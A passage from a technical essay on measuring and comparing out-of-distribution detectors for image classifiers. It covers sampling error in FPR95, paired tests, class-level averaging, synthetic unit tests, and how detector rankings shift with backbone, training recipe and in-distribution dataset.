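On ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images, this factor lowers the predicted standard deviation for EVA02-L from 1.50 to 1.23 points, which matches the observed value. The average over the subsets differed from the full result by at most 0.13 points for any combination of network and dataset. A small test set therefore makes FPR95 noisier but doesn't bias it, so the small size of Fi-ImageNet-1K can't explain its high error rates.

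The threshold is itself an estimate, since it comes from a limited number of ID images. If there are $m$ of them, the combined error is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{F(1-F)}{n} + r^2\,\frac{0.05\times0.95}{m}$$

Here $r$ is the density of OOD scores at the threshold divided by the density of ID scores there. Lowering the threshold enough to accept one more percentage point of the ID images lets through about $r$ more percentage points of the OOD images. For detector A, $r$ is 1.9. With 48,365 ID images, the threshold contributes an error of only 0.19 points, which is negligible beside the 1.93 points from 655 OOD images. With 1,000 ID images, it would contribute 1.3 points. The threshold error also matters when the OOD set is large. With ImageNet-OOD's roughly 31,800 images, the first term is only 0.28 points, so 0.19 is no longer negligible.

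The OOD-positive version is noisier on small test sets because its threshold depends on the highest-scoring 5% of OOD images, which is only 33 images in a set of 655. For detector A, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the ID-positive version.

### Comparing two detectors on the same images

On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the gap between the best and second-best scores is less than three points for each of the eight main backbones. Rozumnyi and colleagues consider this comparable to the sampling error and sensibly avoid ranking the top scores. But the error of a single result is not the error of a difference. Two detectors tested on the same photographs usually find many of the same ones difficult, and the difference depends only on the images where their decisions differ. If $b$ images get past only the first detector and $c$ only the second, then

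$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With EVA02-L, for example, MSP accepts about 462 of the 655 images and Mahalanobis++ about 426, a difference of 5.5 points. If the two scores had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of that difference would be 2.6 points, making it only just significant at the usual 5% level. But they were tested on the same images, so the standard error depends on how many images they disagree on, which the published totals don't show. If they disagreed on 60, with 48 accepted only by MSP and 12 only by Mahalanobis++, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the difference would be clear. If they disagreed on 290, about the number expected if their errors were unrelated, the standard error would again be 2.6 points. Readers can count the disagreements when authors publish the score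 of every image.

Rabinowitz and colleagues make paired comparisons with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and relative size of each difference. They chose it over the t-test because reusing the same data probably violates the t-test's assumption of independence. But the signed-rank test also assumes independent differences, and the same unknown images appear with all five sets of known images, so the p-values, some below one in a million, probably overstate the evidence. The p-values also don't measure the size of an improvement. With ConvNeXtV2-H on NINCO, COSTARR's OOSA was 75.6% and PostMax's was 75.5%.

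A paired bootstrap also accounts for error in the threshold. It resamples the ID and OOD images with replacement, recomputes both detectors' thresholds and FPR95 values on each resample, and records the difference in FPR95. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

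## Comparing detectors across classes, datasets and models

A detector's error rate varies with the kind of unfamiliar object, but papers usually report a single average. That average depends on the choice of classes, datasets and backbones, and on how much weight each class or dataset gets. Any of these choices can change which detector scores best, even with clean images and precise measurements.

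### Averaging over classes or over images

NINCO's 64 classes differ in size, so there are two natural averages. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images and the detector accepts a share $F_k$ of them, then

$$\text{mean FPR} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_k F_k, \qquad \text{pooled FPR} = \frac{\sum_k n_k F_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Unlike the mean, the pooled figure gives larger classes more weight. The two averages can rank two detectors differently, as this invented example shows:

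| Class | Images | Accepted by detector C | Accepted by detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamanders | 150 | 60 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
| Clams | 50 | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |
| Mean over classes | | 25% | 30% |
| Pooled over images | 200 | 32.5% | 25% |

Detector C is better by the mean and detector D by the pooled figure. The gap between the two averages depends on whether the larger classes are also the harder ones:

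$$\text{pooled FPR} - \text{mean FPR} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k, F_k)}{\bar n}$$

On NINCO, the gap between the pooled FPR and the mean across classes can be small. For the leading ViT with the Mahalanobis score, the published class results give a pooled FPR of about 26.8% and a mean of 27.5%. The mean is still the better choice, because a class's size mostly reflects how many usable photographs the authors found. But neither average reflects how often a system will encounter each class in use.

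### The curve over classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution of class results. For each error rate $x$, their cumulative curve shows the share of classes on which the detector's FPR95 is $x$ or lower:

$$G(x) = \frac{\text{number of classes with } F_k \le x}{64}, \qquad \text{mean FPR} = \int_0^1 \big(1-G(x)\big)\,dx$$

A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left and stays close to the top, and the area above it equals the mean FPR. For the ViT with Mahalanobis, the curve is at 45% when $x$ is 10%, because the detector accepts at most a tenth of the images in each of 29 classes. When $x$ is 50%, the curve is only at 73%, because the detector accepts more than half of the images in each of 17 classes.

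Two detectors with almost the same mean can have very different curves. On the ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, max-logit has a mean FPR of 41.1% and ViM 41.5%. ViM accepts at most 10% of the images in at least 12 classes, but more than 80% in 11 others. Max-logit has only six classes at each extreme. A user who can tolerate moderate errors in every class might prefer max-logit, while ViM would suit one whose unfamiliar objects are among its easy classes.

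The curve doesn't show which classes those are, because it sorts the results separately for each detector. A detector that fails on food could have the same curve as one that fails on sea animals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the results for each class. An improvement across most classes is stronger evidence than the same gain in the mean, which might come from a few classes that happen to suit a new score.

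### Seventeen synthetic tests

Some inputs should be so easy to reject that it makes little sense to average a detector's results on them with its results on photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of such inputs, which they call "unit tests", with 400 synthetic images each. They include plain black, white and grey images, images of one random colour, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.

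A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The authors suggest this limit but let users choose another. They leave the tests out of the NINCO mean and report the number of failures, which should be zero, next to it.

ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 backbones, although some of the best scores on natural photographs came from these detectors. Cosine and relative cosine did so on only seven. The table shows the FPR95 for a few combinations.

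| Backbone | Score | Black | White | Grey | One random colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K | Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, no extra data | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
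| ConvNeXt-B, no extra data | Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |

The black and white results are all 0% or 100% because all black images are identical after resizing, as are all white ones, so each test effectively has a single input. The tests also overlap, so a detector that fails on black, white and grey images may have one weakness rather than three.

Müller and Hein's finding about short feature vectors may explain part of the pattern, since a blank image might well produce a short vector. The cosine score ignores vector length, which would fit its better results.

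It is debatable whether these failures should count against a detector. A few lines of code can catch a black frame before it reaches the network, so it would be odd to reject the detector that is best at spotting unfamiliar animals because it misses black frames. But covered lenses and broken cameras are common, and a developer can write such checks only for faults they anticipate. Smooth random patterns, which several detectors also accept, are harder to catch with a simple rule.

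A detector can also pass the tests and still do poorly on photographs. A large CLIP model that compared images with class names passed all 17 tests, but its mean FPR on NINCO was 67.1%. It therefore seems right to report the test results separately, as pass or fail. A failure should block deployment until someone fixes it or adds a check, but it shouldn't decide which score is better at recognising new classes.

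### How the ranking changes with the backbone

In the same evaluation, seven of the eleven scores had the lowest mean FPR on at least one backbone. Relative cosine was best most often, on ten of the 26 backbones, while relative Mahalanobis was best on six and Mahalanobis on only two, both ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The test images also affect which backbone looks best. With MSP, the ViTs pretrained with CLIP did best on the older contaminated sets, but a ConvNeXt-B did best on NINCO.

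ReAct's performance varies widely between models. Its mean FPR was the lowest of any score on the SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K (37.4%) but by far the highest on a ResNet-50 (97.4%). Yet in Lee and Kang's comparison, ReAct slightly beat MSP on NINCO with another ResNet-50. The first ResNet-50 had been trained with a newer recipe that raised its accuracy to 80.4%, about four points above the original. The two evaluations also chose ReAct's ceiling differently, so the recipe may not be the only cause of the different results.

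Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied the effect of the training recipe directly by testing 21 scores on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Their eight OOD sets included SSB-hard, NINCO, the unit tests, and small pictures of digits and clothes.

They then split the variation in AUROC by source. The kind of OOD image explained 34%. The next largest part, 21%, came from the interaction between recipe and score, which is the part of a result that can't be predicted from the average performance of each. When they excluded the near-OOD sets, where all the scores perform poorly, this share rose to 33%.

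Many of the scores did best, or nearly best, on the network trained with the original recipe, which is also the network researchers usually use to develop new scores. ReAct, for example, depends on OOD images producing unusually large feature values, and recipes that blend training images together, such as MixUp and CutMix, change those values. Krumpl and colleagues call scores like ReAct and SCALE specialists.

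The paper contrasts these specialists with generalists such as GRAM, a 2020 score that compares feature statistics from several layers of the network. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the original network. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, with GRAM at 6.5. A specialist can therefore rank better than a generalist on average and still do badly on a particular network.

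As in the NINCO paper, more accurate classifiers were not reliably better detectors. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, there was almost no relationship (−0.08).

The exact shares are only a rough guide, because they depend on the mix of training recipes. Many of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input, and few people would choose such a network for ordinary use. The ranks also depend partly on how well the detectors reject digits and synthetic patterns. Even so, a result from one ResNet-50 is weak evidence of how well a score works in general.

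Results on smaller images agree. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared scores on four datasets with 10 to 200 classes. With convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less like the training data. With ViTs, scores that measure how poorly the main feature directions can reconstruct an image usually led. The paper reports groups of scores that a statistical test can't tell apart, rather than a single winner, which is sensible when the differences are small.

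### How the ranking changes with the known classes

ImageNet is only one possible set of known classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores with CLIP on 17 in-distribution (ID) datasets. The scores are zero-shot, so CLIP needs no training on the ID dataset.

Five of the seven detectors are familiar: MSP, max-logit, energy, Mahalanobis and Jiang and colleagues' negative labels. MCM is MSP without CLIP's large scaling factor, so its probabilities are much flatter. GL-MCM adds a comparison for each part of the image. The table gives FPR95 for six of the datasets.

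| ID dataset | MSP | Max-logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68% | 75% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35% | 24% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
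| Infograph (infographics) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 49% |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 52.4% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

(The mean and worst rows leave out the seventeenth dataset, Textures, because some of its photographs were also among the OOD images.)

Every score exceeded 80% on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis had the lowest mean but was nearly useless on ImageNet. Negative labels were best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Five scores need only class names and the image. In a separate comparison with two other vision-language models, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, the best of these five changed with the model in seven of 13 cases.

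De la Jara and colleagues explain these reversals with two properties of an image's similarities $\ell_c$ to the class names:

$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$$

An image's level is its similarity to the best-matching name, and its sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average across all names. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 has a level of 0.30 and a sharpness of 0.10. Lowering all three similarities by 0.10 reduces the level to 0.20 but leaves the sharpness unchanged. An image with similarities 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 also has a level of 0.30, but its sharpness is only 0.01.

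MCM can't detect the uniform drop, because a softmax depends only on differences. With $K$ names, and similarities as close together as CLIP's, MCM is almost purely a measure of sharpness, while energy mostly follows the average similarity:

$$s_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\big(1+\text{sharpness}\big), \qquad s_{\text{energy}} \approx \log K + \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_c \ell_c$$

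This fits the table well. An ImageNet photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 varied names much better than the rest, so sharpness is useful. A photograph of a bird matches many of the 200 bird names in CUB-200, so its best match stands out less, but the level of that match is far higher than for a picture without a bird. Satellite images match no name sharply, so MCM, which measures sharpness, has almost no signal to use.

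Max-logit also fell further behind MCM as the number of ImageNet classes grew. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary classifiers, where having many similar classes was a reason to prefer max-logit over MSP. The effect of adding classes therefore seems to depend on the kind of backbone.

The performance of detectors that use negative labels depends on which words are added as labels. The usual selection procedure picked nearly the same words for other datasets as for ImageNet, with an overlap of about 90%. Compared with MCM, the negative labels lowered FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on MNIST.

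A combined score tests this explanation by ranking each image on its original score, its level and its sharpness, and using the lowest of the three ranks. On five datasets, this reduced the gap between the best and worst of five scores from 29.9 points to 3.3. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise made MCM worse, so the benefit did not come just from adding more ways to reject an image. But on ImageNet, GL-MCM improved only from 53.1% to 52.7%, and with SigLIP 2 the combined score did worse than plain MCM on both ImageNet tests.

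The finding that every score fails somewhere needs qualifying, because for most of the datasets, the OOD images came from the five sets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, and the authors did not remove classes that overlapped with the ID data. For example, NINCO's images of donuts and French fries come from Food-101, which is one of the 17 ID datasets. The authors call these comparisons stress tests. On the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST datasets, which have OOD sets of their own, five of the seven scores still exceed 80% in at least one case, but max-logit's worst result is 75% and GL-MCM's is 68%. The reversals between datasets remain, so the main conclusion holds.

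### Average, worst case or intended use

De la Jara and colleagues want papers to report the result on the worst dataset as well as the average. That is reasonable for a safety measure, because a low average does little to help someone whose own images are the exception. But the worst result depends on what the test includes, and adding a harder class can only make it worse.

The comparison can also depend on a single class. With the leading ViT, Mahalanobis does worst on NINCO's fur seals, accepting 98% of them, while ViM does worst on a tree-kangaroo class, accepting 93%. ViM is therefore the better score by worst-class FPR, although its mean FPR is five points higher. Over each score's six worst classes, the average FPR is 86.1% for Mahalanobis and 86.7% for ViM, practically a tie. An average over the worst tenth of the classes is therefore more informative than the single worst class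 and less sensitive to sampling error.

If someone knows what a system is likely to encounter, they can weight the classes to match:

$$\text{expected FPR} = \sum_k w_k F_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

This can reverse the ranking too. One example is a set of ten indoor objects from NINCO: cables, doors, water dispensers, fire extinguishers, gramophones, high heels, scissors, staplers, walkers and Windsor chairs. With equal weights, Mahalanobis has an average FPR95 of 25.8% on the leading ViT, and ViM has 18.9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from doors and high heels, so it is weak evidence for using ViM indoors. A developer should choose the classes before looking at the results, and preferably collect more of them.

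The class average is still a sensible headline figure for a paper not aimed at a particular use, if the paper reports the class results and the worst tenth beside it.

### Choosing the best of 21

Many comparisons report only the best-performing score for each backbone and dataset. Rozumnyi and colleagues did this with 21 scores on EVA02-L. One objection is that nobody could use a detector this way, because choosing the best score for each dataset requires knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

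The results for the 17 ID datasets show how much this can matter. Choosing the best score separately for each of the 16 datasets in the average gives a mean FPR95 of 22%, compared with 35% for the best single score, Mahalanobis. Choosing each dataset's score by its average on the other 15 is more realistic and gives 48%. The 48% is somewhat pessimistic, because Mahalanobis and negative labels have such similar averages that leaving out one dataset can change the choice. Even so, the 22% is far better than what is achievable in practice.

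Chance adds a smaller bias. If 21 scores were equally good and their measurements had independent errors of 1.9 points, about the standard error on Fi-ImageNet-1K, the lowest measurement would be about 3.6 points too low on average. The real bias is smaller because all the scores are tested on the same photographs and tend to make similar mistakes.

How serious the objection is depends on the claim. Rozumnyi and colleagues mainly claim that Fi-ImageNet-1K is hard, and choosing the best of 21 scores makes that claim more convincing, since even the best score accepts 65% of the images. Their claim that the set is 3.8 times as hard as NINCO is less secure, because it compares two minimums, each chosen separately for its set. With MSP on EVA02-L for both sets, the ratio is only about 2.4, though the two MSP figures come from different papers that used slightly different ID images.

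A method that recommends several scores can benefit in the same way. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the geometry of a network's training features to predict a shortlist of good scores, without using any OOD images. They judge the list by its regret, the gap in performance between the best score on it and the best score overall, and report 55–80% less regret than with the strongest fixed score. But a user would still have to pick one score from the list, and adding scores to the list can never increase the regret. The prediction may well be useful, but a fairer test would judge a single recommended score.

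The remedy is to choose a score on different data from the data used to test it. Researchers can pick a score using some of the OOD classes and report its result on the others, or choose it on one benchmark and test it unchanged on another. They can still report the best result of the 21 scores as an estimate of what is possible, as long as they state beside it how many scores they tried.
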